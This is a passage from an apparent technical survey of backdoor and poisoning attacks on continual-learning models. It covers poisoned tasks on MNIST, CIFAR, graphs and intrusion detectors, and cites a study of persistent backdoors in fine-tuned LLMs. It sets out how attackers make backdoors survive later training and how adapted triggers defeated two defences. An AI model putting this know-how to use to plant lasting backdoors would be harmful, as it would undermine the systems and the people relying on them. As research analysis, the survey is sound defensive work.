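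Umer and colleagues attacked elastic weight consolidation on two sequences of five tasks, permuted MNIST and Split MNIST, in the task-incremental setting. They added a small visible trigger and a false label to 1% of the training images in all four later tasks, in the last two, or in only the last one. They then measured accuracy on the first task with the trigger on 10%, 25% or 50% of the test images.

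Accuracy on a mixture of triggered and clean images understates the attack's effect, but accuracy on triggered images alone can be calculated from the published figures. When all four later tasks of permuted MNIST were poisoned, the network scored 97.97% on clean images and 68.64% when half of the images carried the trigger. Since 68.64 is the average of 97.97 and 39.31, the network must have classified about 39% of the triggered images correctly. The table gives the same calculation for each attack, in percent.

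| Poisoned tasks | Permuted MNIST, clean | Permuted MNIST, triggered | Split MNIST, clean | Split MNIST, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 97.97 | 39 | 98.58 | 54 |
| 4 and 5 | 98.04 | 83 | 98.25 | 54 |
| 5 only | 98.05 | 85 | 96.36 | 54 |

On permuted MNIST, poison in the last task alone did little damage, which agrees with the asymmetry Zhong and colleagues later found. On Split MNIST, the same attack did as much damage as poison in all four later tasks. Each Split MNIST task has only two digits to choose from, so 54% accuracy is little better than guessing.

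Umer and colleagues noticed that overall accuracy on Split MNIST was slightly lower when they poisoned only the last task than when they poisoned all four. They attribute this to the false labels, which differ from task to task in Split MNIST, and argue that a network links the trigger more strongly to one label than to several. The calculation suggests a simpler explanation, that the difference comes from the clean images, on which the network scored about two points lower when they poisoned only the last task. Triggered accuracy was about the same in all three attacks.

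They also call the result "targeted forgetting", which can mislead because the network retained the first task. It still recognised at least 96% of that task's clean images, but it had learned a response to the trigger that overrode its earlier training.

In 2021, Umer and Polikar extended the attack to an invisible trigger and to five methods, three with penalties and two with generative replay. They used rotated MNIST, where each task turns all the digits by a different fixed angle of up to 60 degrees, and again poisoned 1% of the training images in tasks 2 to 5. In the domain-incremental setting, accuracy on the first task fell from 87–97%, depending on the method, to 9–12%. The trigger was on every test image except the 0s, so accuracy of about 10% means that the network recognised the real 0s and classified nearly everything else as "0", the label the attacker had chosen. Unlike the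 results of Zhong and colleagues, this one shows an attacker controlling the output for a task whose own training data were clean.

Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, then let the attacker poison only the last task. At the same 1% rate, accuracy on the first task of rotated MNIST still fell to between 10% and 14% for all five methods. Under the account that Zhong and colleagues later proposed, the attack should have been much weaker.

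For the penalty methods, the likely reason is that the tasks resemble one another. A digit rotated by 20 degrees shares many features with the same digit rotated by 40, whereas two different shuffles of its pixels share almost none. Umer and Polikar say their attack uses this similarity. However, the experiments on rotated and permuted MNIST also differed in the trigger and in whether the network received the task's identity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of task similarity.

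The attack on generative replay succeeded instead because the network trained directly on poisoned examples of the task under attack, so it is hardly evidence that poison spreads from one task to another. Umer and Polikar changed the attack to counter the clean images of the first task that the generator keeps producing. Their attacker takes images from the first task, adds the trigger and a false label, and hides them among the data for a later task. The attacker therefore needs some of the first task's data. Zhong and colleagues' attacker has only the current task's data, which may explain why poisoning the last task did much less harm to earlier tasks in their work.

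The map company's monthly photographs are probably closer to rotated digits than to shuffled ones, because they show many of the same signs under different conditions. A supplier who has sent photographs every month also has the old ones. The weak backward spread on permuted MNIST is therefore little reassurance for such a company.

### Harder images and better learners

Zhong and colleagues repeated part of their study in the class-incremental setting on CIFAR photographs, which are harder to classify than MNIST's grey 28-by-28-pixel digits. They tested four replay methods on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. Again, poison affected other tasks and the attack distributed across several tasks worked, but both effects were weaker than on MNIST.

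Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models forgot the backdoor. A backdoor planted in one task can affect later ones only if the network learns the trigger and retains it, and the methods they tested retained little of what they learned from these photographs. They expect better continual learners to be clearly vulnerable on CIFAR as well. If they are right, the results were weaker because the learners were poor, and reducing forgetting would make cross-task attacks more dangerous.

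*Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024) provides some evidence from attacks on a stronger family of methods, which keep a large pretrained image model fixed and adapt it to new tasks by training small sets of extra inputs, called prompts. The experiments used ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other depictions of 200 kinds of object. The attacker supplies the images for one class, knows nothing about the company's model and cannot change any labels. The attacker alters at most 25 images, about 0.1% of the whole training set, to try to make the model assign any image containing the trigger to that class.

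In a sequence of ten tasks, Nguyen and colleagues placed the attacker's class in the first, fourth or tenth. At the end of training, the attack success rate over images from all ten tasks was above 99% in every case, for both methods tested. When the class was in the tenth task, the model had already trained on the other nine, so the backdoor must also have worked on almost all images from those earlier tasks. The success rate was slightly higher when the class came later, the reverse of the asymmetry on permuted MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since less training follows a backdoor planted late.

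These results show that poison can spread between tasks in capable learners, even when the attacker chooses the output and uses no false labels. They are a less direct test of the prediction that better learners are more vulnerable, because Nguyen and colleagues also used a much more sophisticated attack. Their attacker trains a substitute model on other data and designs the trigger to keep working while that model learns new tasks. The attacker also makes the trigger stronger at test time than in the poisoned images.

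When tested on two of the same methods, an existing attack worked well after the first task but weakened sharply as training continued. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (2026) also reports that existing attacks weaken substantially over a sequence of tasks. A learner that forgets less therefore does not necessarily retain a simple backdoor. It may retain a backdoor only if the attacker designed the trigger to last.

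### Detecting the poison after each task

Zhong and colleagues also tested activation clustering, a way to find the poisoned images from the patterns of activity they produce inside the network. The network labels a real 0 as "0" because of its shape and a poisoned 7 as "0" because of the trigger, so the two images produce different patterns.

After each task, the defender sorts the training images by the class the model predicts and records the activity of the neurons in one of the last hidden layers. For each class, the defender reduces this activity to two numbers per image and divides the images into two clusters. The silhouette score measures how cleanly the clusters separate. A high score suggests that the class contains two kinds of image, and the defender then compares the size of each cluster with the expected number of poisoned images. Finally, the defender corrects the labels of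 the suspicious images and retrains the model on them.

In the test, Zhong and colleagues used generative replay in the domain-incremental setting and poisoned 3,000 images, or 5% of the tenth task, all labelled 0. Class 0 had the highest silhouette score of the ten classes. One of its two clusters contained 3,021 images, of which 2,896 were poisoned, so the method found 96.53% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 125 clean ones.

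The conditions favoured the defender. Permuted MNIST has about 6,000 real 0s in each task, so roughly a third of the images in class 0 were poisoned, and dividing the class into two clusters was very likely to separate them. At a poison rate of 0.1%, only 60 poisoned images would be mixed with the 6,000, and the two clusters might well reflect a natural difference in handwriting instead. The comparison of cluster sizes also uses the poison rate, which a real defender would not know. Zhong and colleagues ran the check immediately after the poisoned task, while its training images were still available.

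Finally, Zhong and colleagues measured how many poisoned images the method found but did not report how the model behaved after the repair. The method missed 104 poisoned images. In the experiment with elastic weight consolidation, 60 in the first task had been enough to make the trigger work across all ten tasks.

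## Do backdoors survive later training, or are they forgotten?

Some of the best evidence that later training can erase backdoors comes from Guo and colleagues, who went on to build stronger attacks. They planted three standard backdoors in the first of Split CIFAR-10's five tasks, using the original *BadNets* attack, an attack whose trigger varies from image to image, and a clean-label attack. The network then learned the other four tasks from clean data with "learning without forgetting". All three backdoors failed after two or three further tasks.

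To find out why, Guo and colleagues drew heat maps of the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. After the first task, the network relied on the trigger and labelled a triggered photograph of a dog as a cat. As it learned more tasks, it came to rely on the dog's face and labelled the photograph correctly. The attacks also failed with generative replay: the clean-label attack at the second task, *BadNets* at the third and the varying trigger at the fourth.

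Under "learning without forgetting", the backdoors were fading but had not disappeared. The three attacks still had average success rates between 73% and 75%. Each heat map describes only one photograph, so it can't show that an attack failed overall. If a success rate starts at 95% and falls by the same amount with each task, an average of 75% over five tasks leaves it at 55% at the end. Even a 55% success rate could be useful to a supplier who wants the map company's classifier to misread a particular sign.

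### Fading under ordinary fine-tuning

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, had already reported that backdoors fade in models that are regularly fine-tuned without any anti-forgetting method. Their attacker controls only data and can poison it once, either before the model's release or in its first update. They trained a network on half of MNIST or half of CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it 15 times on new images. At the poisoned stage, they added a trigger to 10% of the images. To simulate gradual changes in the data, they rotated the MNIST digits another 4 degrees before each update, or shifted the colours of the CIFAR-10 photographs a little further.

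Without updates, accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs. Regular fine-tuning kept accuracy close to its original level and also gradually weakened the backdoor. This happened with all three triggers tested, on both datasets.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues measure survival by counting the clean updates during which the attack success rate stays above 50%. Backdoors planted during the original training usually survived longer than those planted during an update. Conspicuous triggers lasted longer than faint ones, and larger changes in the data shortened survival. Raising the poison rate lengthened survival up to a point, but beyond that survival shortened and eventually fell to zero.

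That last result does not fit their theory. They prove that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor, and that a higher poison rate requires more steps. But the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, and clean data of the same kind as the original. Clean training on such a loss always ends at the same place, whatever poison came before. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the backdoor may still work at some of them, so whether it fades in practice depends on where clean training moves the weights.

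### How a clean update changes a backdoor

Let L_b(θ) be the model's loss on triggered inputs when the attacker's label counts as the right answer. A low L_b therefore means a working backdoor. Let g_b be the gradient of L_b, and g_c the gradient of the loss that the company is minimising on clean data. As in the analysis of accumulating poison, one training step with learning rate η changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_c and the backdoor loss to approximately

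L_b(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η g_b · g_c

Clean training therefore strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions and weakens it when they point in opposing directions. If they are at right angles, the training step has almost no effect on the backdoor.

For example, a model might have two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a backdoor loss of 0.5 with gradient g_b = (2, 1). A clean batch with gradient (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with g_b, so training on it would lower the backdoor loss to 0.2. A batch with gradient (−1, 2) has a dot product of 0 and would leave the loss at 0.5, while one with gradient (−2, 1) has a dot product of −3 and would raise it to 0.8. With the usual loss for classifiers, the model initially gives a triggered input the attacker's label with 61% probability. The first batch would raise that probability to 82%, the second would leave it unchanged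 and the third would lower it to 45%.

The approximation is least useful for a backdoor that the model has learned well. Training has then brought L_b close to a minimum, where g_b is almost zero, so the product is almost zero whatever the clean data look like. The next term in the expansion decides the outcome:

(η²/2) g_c · H_b g_c

H_b contains the second derivatives of L_b, which measure how sharply the backdoor loss curves in each direction. At a minimum of L_b, the H_b term cannot be negative, so a clean update either leaves the backdoor unchanged or damages it. Suppose a clean update moves one weight by 0.5. If the curvature for that weight is 8, the backdoor loss rises by 1, which reduces the probability of the backdoor output from near 100% to 37%. If the curvature is 0.08, the loss rises by 0.01 and the probability stays at about 99%.

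The term grows with the square of the learning rate, which fits another finding by Li, Bhagoji and colleagues. Raising the fine-tuning learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced backdoor survival to zero, but accuracy also fell to 91% on the digits and 60% on the photographs. With a schedule that raised the learning rate and then lowered it, most backdoors did not survive a single update, and accuracy stayed at 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs.

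Both formulas describe one small step, but a month of training takes thousands of steps and the gradients change along the way, so agreement at the start does not guarantee agreement later. g_c also includes the contribution of any penalty or replayed examples that the company uses. The loss is only a rough guide to the attack success rate, because the model's answer changes only when another label becomes more probable than the attacker's. The backdoor loss can therefore rise for some time before the success rate changes.

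Even so, the formulas suggest that a backdoor is more likely to survive later training if its gradient agrees with that of clean training, if its loss is flat around the current weights, or if it depends on weights that clean training hardly moves. Researchers have tried all three approaches.

### Faded backdoors that come back

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats learning the clean task, learning the backdoor and removing the backdoor as three tasks in a sequence. It builds on an earlier finding that clean and backdoor gradients tend to be orthogonal. Under a simplified theory in which a network's output changes linearly with its weights, the paper shows that complete removal requires training that pushes directly against the backdoor's direction while staying orthogonal to the clean task.

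A company that trains on next month's photographs would meet this condition only by accident. Ordinary updates could therefore lower the attack's success rate while leaving much of the backdoor in the weights. Zhu, Wei and colleagues show that this can happen even after deliberate removal. They took models in which three leading defences had reduced the success rate to a low level, and briefly fine-tuned them on data that included a few poisoned examples. In most cases the rate jumped above 80%. Models that had never contained the backdoor resisted the same fine-tuning.

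These models had gone through a defence, not a sequence of new tasks, so a backdoor that fades during continual learning may behave differently. If it behaves the same way, the map company could not rely on a low success rate in August, because a supplier could revive January's backdoor in September with a handful of photographs. This would take far less poison than planting a new backdoor.

### Flat regions

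*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to make backdoors last by using methods from continual learning. It describes an attacker who trains the whole model and then gives it to a victim, who fine-tunes it on a small clean dataset. The attacker treats this fine-tuning as a new task that could make the model forget the backdoor.

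The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains on clean and poisoned data with an algorithm that looks for weights where the loss is low and flat. In the second, the attacker simulates the victim's fine-tuning on clean data, using a penalty like those used to reduce forgetting to keep the weights near their earlier values.

Pham and colleagues tested the result by measuring the model at points along a straight line from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned ones. The attack success rate dropped almost to zero by the end of the line with a conventional backdoor, but stayed high throughout with their method. Clean accuracy hardly changed with the conventional backdoor. They found this on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a standard collection of road-sign photographs.

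The clean gradients also remained small during fine-tuning, probably because the model had already been trained on similar data. Small gradients and low curvature both shrink the second-order term, so the method helps the backdoor survive in two ways. But the victim in these experiments fine-tunes only once, on more examples of classes the model has already learned. A new task with unfamiliar classes would produce much larger gradients and could move the weights out of the flat region.

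### Weights that hardly move

Guo and colleagues looked for parts of the network where later training would not disturb a backdoor. They trained a ResNet18 image network on the first task of Split CIFAR-10, then picked the 200 neurons most important to that task and another 200 at random. They measured importance with the diagonal Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation also uses to set its penalties. The network then learned four more tasks with A-GEM, a replay method that stores old examples. During those tasks, the weights of the important neurons moved by 0.05 on average and those of the random neurons by 0.36.

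An appendix to the same paper gives averages of 0.30 and 0.90 for what appears to be the same comparison. The earlier pair may average increases and decreases, which partly cancel, while the appendix may count only the size of each change. Both pairs support the same conclusion, but the ratio is seven to one in the earlier pair and three to one in the appendix.

Guo and colleagues explain the stability by showing that different tasks relied on mostly different neurons. The largest overlap between the important neurons of any two tasks was 6.4%. If later tasks barely rely on a neuron, training on them is unlikely to change it much.

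They used these observations to build two attacks. In the "blind" attack, the attacker tampers with the training code, so they need neither the company's data nor its settings. The altered code adds triggers to some of the company's examples and includes them in the loss. It also penalises updates that would weaken what the model learned in earlier tasks, including the backdoor.

The "latent" attack requires complete control over the training of one task. The attacker cannot know how later tasks will change the weights, but the neurons most important to the current task are largely the ones that will change little. The attacker therefore ties the trigger to those neurons, partly by changing their weights directly, and keeps the loss on clean data low enough to avoid suspicion.

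Guo and colleagues tested each attack on six anti-forgetting methods, two network designs and three datasets, placing the trigger on 5% of the first task's examples. The blind attack had a success rate of at least 90% in 32 of the 36 combinations, and its lowest rate was 85%. The latent attack reached at least 90% in 26 combinations, and its lowest rate was 82.02%, with context-dependent gating on Split CIFAR-10.

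Only the latent attack tests whether a backdoor survives later training, because the training that follows it is clean. The blind attack's code runs during every task and maintains the backdoor, so the later training is never clean. Its results show that a compromised library can keep a backdoor in place for as long as the company uses the library. This is a serious risk, but it is different from a backdoor surviving clean training.

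Either attack would probably come from someone who maintains the training software, a contractor who ran one month's update, or whoever trained the model the map company started from. None of the company's four suppliers could carry out either attack by sending photographs, so neither is data poisoning in the ordinary sense. The standard backdoors that faded are closer to what a supplier could do.

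The best evidence that stable neurons matter is a comparison in Guo and colleagues' study. When they tied the trigger to random neurons, the backdoor loss rose sharply from the second task onwards, but when they tied it to important neurons, the loss stayed low through all five tasks in twenty repetitions of the experiment.

With ResNet18, the latent attack lowered average clean accuracy by 3.9 percentage points for penalty methods and 5.2 for replay methods. A company would notice a loss of that size if it had an honestly trained model to compare with, but a company that outsourced the task has no such model.

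The backdoor also weakened slowly. When Guo and colleagues started the attack at different points in permuted MNIST, the success rate fell by up to 1.4 points per task on average with elastic weight consolidation. At that rate, a backdoor that starts at 95% would fall to 60% after 25 tasks. A text version of the attack, which inserted a name into messages from online discussion groups, showed a similar decline. Its success rate averaged 93.4% over ten tasks but was 85% in the last. Sequences of five or ten tasks are short for a system that a company updates every month.

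Other triggers worked nearly as well in the photographs. Randomising the trigger's position and colour lowered the attack's success rate by 2 to 5 points. When the trigger was an ordinary object placed in front of a camera, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with "learning without forgetting" and 82% with generative replay.

### Tests against two defences

Guo and colleagues also tested the latent attack against two existing defences, SentiNet and I-BAU, using ResNet18 trained on Split CIFAR-10 with "learning without forgetting". SentiNet looks for a region of the image that determines the model's answer, then checks whether pasting that region onto other images produces the same answer. I-BAU searches for small changes to the input that disrupt the model as a trigger would, then retrains the model to ignore them.

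SentiNet and I-BAU both reduced the model's clean accuracy more than the backdoor's attack success rate. SentiNet lowered clean accuracy from 83% to 81% and attack success from 90% to 89.5%, while I-BAU lowered them to 79% and 88%.

However, the researchers had adapted the attack to each defence beforehand. Against SentiNet, they trained the model so that its heat map for a triggered image resembled the one for a clean image. Against I-BAU, they first reconstructed the kind of disturbance a defender would find, then trained the model to resist it. An attacker who controls a task's training and knows which defence to expect can evidently beat both. The tests do not show how the defences would perform against the unmodified attack, or against a supplier who cannot influence the training.

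### When the model must tell all classes apart

The experiments on the latent attack appear to have told the model which task each input belonged to. Elastic weight consolidation reached almost 100% on clean Split MNIST, a score that van de Ven and colleagues obtained only in the task-incremental setting, where the model is given this information. Knowing the task makes it easy for the model to use separate neurons for each one. In class-incremental learning, the model has to compare new classes with old ones, so later training is more likely to change the neurons that the old classes depend on.

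*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (ICML 2026) reports this problem. The strongest earlier attack depends on the neurons important to a task remaining stable, which they do not in class-incremental learning. According to the paper, a set of patterns in the network's shallow layers, the ones closest to the input, does remain stable. These layers detect simple features such as edges, which most new classes share with old ones.

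The paper's own attack uses that stability. The attacker trains a substitute model on a series of stand-in tasks and records its weights as they change. The attacker then looks for one trigger that produces the chosen label in every recorded version of the model, and concentrates the trigger's effect in the shallow layers. The real model receives only a small number of manipulated examples early in its training. The attack's final success rate was high on all the benchmarks.

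This attacker resembles a supplier more than Guo and colleagues' attacker does, because the attack enters through data. Its success depends on how well the substitute predicts how the real model will change. A supplier who knows that the map company adds new kinds of road sign every few months could probably build reasonable stand-in tasks. A supplier who knows nothing about the company's model or its future data would have to hope that most networks change in similar ways.

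The claim about shallow layers may not hold for every network. In a small network on Split MNIST, Guo and colleagues found that early layers changed more than the last layer for five of the six methods they studied. Only elastic weight consolidation showed the expected pattern of stable early layers and a changing last layer. This result and the earlier claim come from different settings, and a network with three hidden layers may not have shallow layers in the same sense as a deep image model. An attacker would have to find out which layers are stable in the kind of network the victim uses.

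### Thirty-five tasks on graphs

The longest sequences come from graph learning, where the data are linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. A graph neural network classifies each item by combining its features with those of its neighbours, layer by layer. A trigger is a small cluster of extra items attached to the item the attacker wants misclassified.

In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted eight existing graph backdoors in the first of 35 tasks, and all eight decayed. They also adapted two attacks from other fields. One is the latent attack by Guo and colleagues. The other, from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks Under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026), aligns the gradients of poisoned and clean data in language models. The table gives attack success rates in percent after the last task. Each range covers several datasets, with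 20 to 35 tasks, and several anti-forgetting methods.

| Attack | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Eight existing graph attacks | 47–69 | 3–7 |
| Latent attack by Guo and colleagues | 78–85 | 3–6 |
| Gradient alignment by Cui and colleagues | 85–91 | 58–68 |
| *BadGCL* | 97–100 | 95–100 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the model chooses only between the two classes in each task in the task-incremental setting, but among up to 70 classes in the class-incremental setting. With two classes, random guessing on inputs with the trigger would give the attacker's label about half the time. Most of the eight older attacks did little better than that, so their backdoors may have been almost as ineffective as in the class-incremental setting.

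The latent attack's drop from around 80% to under 7% supports, but not conclusively, the objection that important neurons stay stable only when the model is told which task it is doing. On the citation data, with one replay method in the class-incremental setting, the model trained without an attack had an average accuracy of 78%, compared with 39% under the latent attack and between 14% and 19% under the eight older attacks. The attacked models had forgotten most of what they had learned, so it is unsurprising that they also forgot the backdoor. Nobody would deploy a system with 14% accuracy, so its weak backdoor is poor evidence about deployed systems.

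Li, Zhao and colleagues' own attack left accuracy practically unchanged, at 77.93%. The attacker first trains the model on clean data from the first task and records the gradient. Next, the attacker adjusts the trigger until the gradient of the backdoor loss resembles the clean one, and until the trigger's effect stays similar from layer to layer as the network combines information from neighbours. A short round of training then plants the backdoor. The backdoor became much less persistent when the researchers removed the requirement that the two gradients be similar.

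They also derive an upper limit on how far the backdoor can fade. In simplified form, after any number of later tasks,

L_b ≤ L_c + δ + Φ + drift

Here L_c is the clean loss on the first task when the attacker leaves, and δ is how much the anti-forgetting method lets that loss increase. Φ is the difference between the backdoor loss and the clean loss when the attacker leaves. The drift terms grow with how far the weights move afterwards. If the attacker has made Φ small and the drift is also small, a method that protects clean performance on the first task must also protect the backdoor. The limit is looser over long sequences because drift adds up with every later update, so the evidence for persistence over 35 tasks comes mainly from the experiments.

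Li, Zhao and colleagues tried five defences designed for graphs. The most effective one reduced the attack's class-incremental success rate from 98.74% to 89.42%, but also lowered clean accuracy by nine points. When they replaced a later task with a repeat of the first one, the success rate rose again, which they interpret as clean training reviving the backdoor. But they describe the repeated task both as benign and as the poisoned one, and if it contained poisoned examples, those alone would explain the rise.

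The attacker in *BadGCL* has even more power than the one behind the latent attack. During the first task, the attacker can see the entire model, knows which anti-forgetting method the company will use, and can freely change the data, the loss and the weights. They have no access to later tasks and don't know what those tasks will contain. This fits a dishonest developer of a starting model much better than a dishonest data supplier.

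### Why the results on MNIST look so different

The fading of the backdoor on CIFAR-10 seems to contradict the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, in which a simple trigger in the first task of permuted MNIST still caused wrong answers after training on nine more tasks. The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Later training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
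| Zhong and colleagues, permuted MNIST | 5% of the first task's data | Nine tasks | Nearly all triggered images misclassified with generative replay |
| Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 10% of the data at one stage | Up to 15 rounds of fine-tuning | Backdoor fades |
| Guo and colleagues, standard attacks on CIFAR-10 | A trigger in the first task | Four tasks | Backdoor fades |
| Guo and colleagues, latent attack | All training for one task | Four to nine tasks | 82–95% success |
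| Pham and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and road signs | All training before release | One clean fine-tuning | Success stays high |
| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet-R | At most 25 images | Up to nine tasks | Above 99% success |

The results differ partly because the studies define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues note that most earlier attacks on continual learners were untargeted, meaning they aimed only to make the model perform worse. Zhong and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, while Guo and colleagues count only the answer the attacker chose. If a model, after several tasks, gives the attacker's label to 30% of triggered images and some other wrong label to another 50%, the attack succeeds 80% of the time by Zhong's measure and 30% by Guo's. A backdoor could therefore stop producing the attacker's label and still score as high as before in an untargeted test.

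The data also matter. With photographs, the methods Zhong and colleagues tested retained much less of what they had learned, and backdoors spread less between tasks. But the dataset cannot be the whole explanation, because Li, Bhagoji and colleagues saw backdoors fade on MNIST too. Their networks had no protection against forgetting, whereas those Zhong and colleagues tested did. This suggests that anti-forgetting methods help backdoors survive, although the two studies also used different triggers, networks and measures of success.

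The labels may also affect whether a backdoor survives. In permuted MNIST, every task uses the same ten digits, so each later task keeps training the network to give the attacker's label, though only for images that really show that digit. In Split CIFAR-10, the attacker's label belongs to a single task. Unless the method replays old examples, later training contains no images of that class and doesn't incidentally reinforce the link between trigger and label. The map company's monthly photographs resemble permuted MNIST in this respect, because stop signs and speed limit signs appear in every delivery.

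Access to the training process explains much of the rest. Most of the attacks that lasted on harder data came from someone who could write the loss, change the weights or train the entire model. The attacks by Nguyen and colleagues and in the ICML paper are exceptions because they entered through data. Both attackers prepared the trigger on a substitute model, which takes more skill than putting a sticker on a sign but doesn't require access to the victim's computers. Nguyen and colleagues' attacker also benefited from the victim's pretrained network staying fixed, which left most of the weights that respond to the trigger unchanged.

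## Do methods that prevent forgetting also protect the poison?

Anti-forgetting methods preserve what a network learned earlier, including anything it learned from an attacker. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* argues that each of the three families can therefore help a backdoor survive. A penalty may limit changes to the weights that carry the backdoor, a store of old examples may replay poisoned ones, and a frozen component keeps its backdoor because later clean data never change it. These arguments follow from how the methods work, but the experimental support for them is uneven. Whether a backdoor survives depends largely on what the method keeps and how often training reuses it.

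| Method | What the company keeps | How poison gets in | Effect on later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored replay | Old examples | The store includes a poisoned example, or an intruder alters the store | The network trains on the poison again |
| Generative replay | A model that imitates old data | The generator learns the trigger | The network trains on fresh copies of the trigger |
| Weight penalty | Old weights and their importance scores | Poisoned data influence both | Important weights resist change |
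| Output penalty | The previous model | That model already responds to the trigger | The old answers persist on new inputs |
| Prompts | A frozen network and small trained inputs | Poisoned images train a prompt | Similar images select the same prompt |
| Separate parts | One component per task | A component trains on the poisoned task | The component stays as it was |

For generative replay, the clearest evidence is still the generator that reproduced a trigger on clean digits in the study by Zhong and colleagues.

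### Stored examples

Suppose the map company makes ten passes over its training data at every update, and a supplier poisons 20 of the 2,000 photographs in the first of ten monthly deliveries. Without replay, the network trains on each poisoned photograph ten times that month and never again, for a total of 200 exposures. With replay, the company might save a random 5% of each delivery, or 100 photographs, and train on everything it has saved along with each new delivery. On average, one of the 20 poisoned photographs is saved. The network trains on it ten more times in each of the nine remaining months, which adds 90 exposures and brings the total to 290.

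If each update makes E passes and there are T tasks, a stored photograph from task k gets E(T − k + 1) exposures. A photograph from the first month gets 100 and one from the last month only 10, so replay most helps poison that arrives early.

A one-shot model that makes ten passes over all ten deliveries would also be exposed to the poison 200 times. The 90 extra exposures are a modest increase, and their timing probably matters more than their number. They come during updates that would otherwise contain no trigger, and the standard backdoors planted by Guo and colleagues faded during such updates.

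The result also depends on luck and on how the company runs its store. There is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of the poisoned photographs enters it. If the store holds only 100 photographs, sampled at random from everything seen so far, the expected number of poisoned ones falls to a half after two months and a third after three. The expected extra exposures then drop from 90 to 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9), or about 28. If the company instead replays one stored photograph for every new one, the expected extra exposures rise to about 566, whether or not the store is capped at 100.

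Replaying the same poisoned photograph probably helps the attacker less than showing the network different ones. In *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022) studied networks that train repeatedly on a small store of clean examples. Such a network overfits the examples, and the region in which it answers correctly shrinks tightly around each one. A network that returns 90 times to one poisoned photograph may likewise memorise it without learning much more about the trigger. None of these studies measured how a backdoor's strength grows with the number of replays.

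### An intruder in the store

An attacker who can write to the store doesn't need a poisoned example to be selected by chance. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a detector that classifies network traffic as normal or as one of seven kinds of attack. The detector learned the eight classes in four tasks of two, with normal traffic only in the first. It stored 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples of each class. Its final accuracy was 99.95% with an untouched store and 0.52% without replay.

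In the first experiment, the intruder gave every stored example a random wrong label. Accuracy fell to 0.53% with the smallest store and 0.52% with the larger ones. The published tables list these results under poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but those figures are the sizes of the store, which was entirely poisoned each time.

The model with flipped labels seems to have learned the last task properly and, for everything else, the false labels that replay preserved. Ariffin and colleagues instead attribute its collapse to assigning almost everything to a single class, but their other figures suggest otherwise. Macro-F1 averages the F1-scores of the eight classes with equal weight. The model without replay, which did put almost everything into one class, scored 0.001, while the model with flipped labels scored 0.21. A model that recognised only the two classes of the last task could score up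 to 0.25, and those two classes make up 0.52% of the test examples, which matches the accuracy that remained.

A company would notice such a collapse immediately. The collapse might also be less complete in practice, because normal traffic would appear in every update and keep training the network to label it correctly. When Ariffin and colleagues included normal traffic in every task, the detector finished with 77% accuracy even without replay, but they did not test either attack in that setting.

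In the second experiment, the intruder planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to some of the stored examples and labelling them as normal traffic, so that real attacks carrying the trigger would pass the detector. Ariffin and colleagues measured the attack success rate after each of three updates for each size of store. Six of the nine rates were between 95% and 100%. The other three were reported as 150%, 199% and 220%, which is impossible because a share of inputs can't exceed 100%.

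These figures come from the way the rate was estimated. The calculation subtracts a clean model's errors from the poisoned model's errors and divides by the number of test examples to which the trigger had just been added. In one case there were only 20 such examples, so ordinary differences between two models could exceed 20 errors. In the other two, triggers from an earlier round were still in the test data and inflated the number of errors. The six remaining results do not have these problems.

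Overall accuracy never fell below 97.76%, and that drop of about 2.2 points probably overstates the harm to ordinary traffic because the test data included the triggered attacks. With the largest store, the last round alone added the trigger to a tenth of the 46,215 test examples in one class, or 2% of the whole test set. If nearly all of those passed as normal, they explain most of the drop. A company that monitored accuracy only on clean traffic might have seen no change.

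The experiment shows that tampering with the store is enough to plant a backdoor, even if every new delivery is clean. At the map company, an attacker would need access to the stored photographs or to the system that labels them, which an outside supplier would not normally have. The experiment does not show how long the backdoor lasts, because the intruder tampered with the store again after every task. It also used only one dataset and one run of each configuration.

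### Choosing what to replay

An insider can do harm through replay without altering any example. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) describes an attack in which the insider controls only which stored examples are replayed. The attack is meant to make the network forget its earlier tasks and does not plant a backdoor.

The company is assumed to log how many examples it replays and which classes they belong to. To avoid notice, the attacker keeps the number fixed and the mix of classes close to normal, and solves

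maximise Σ_c u_c p_c, subject to D(p, p⁰) ≤ δ

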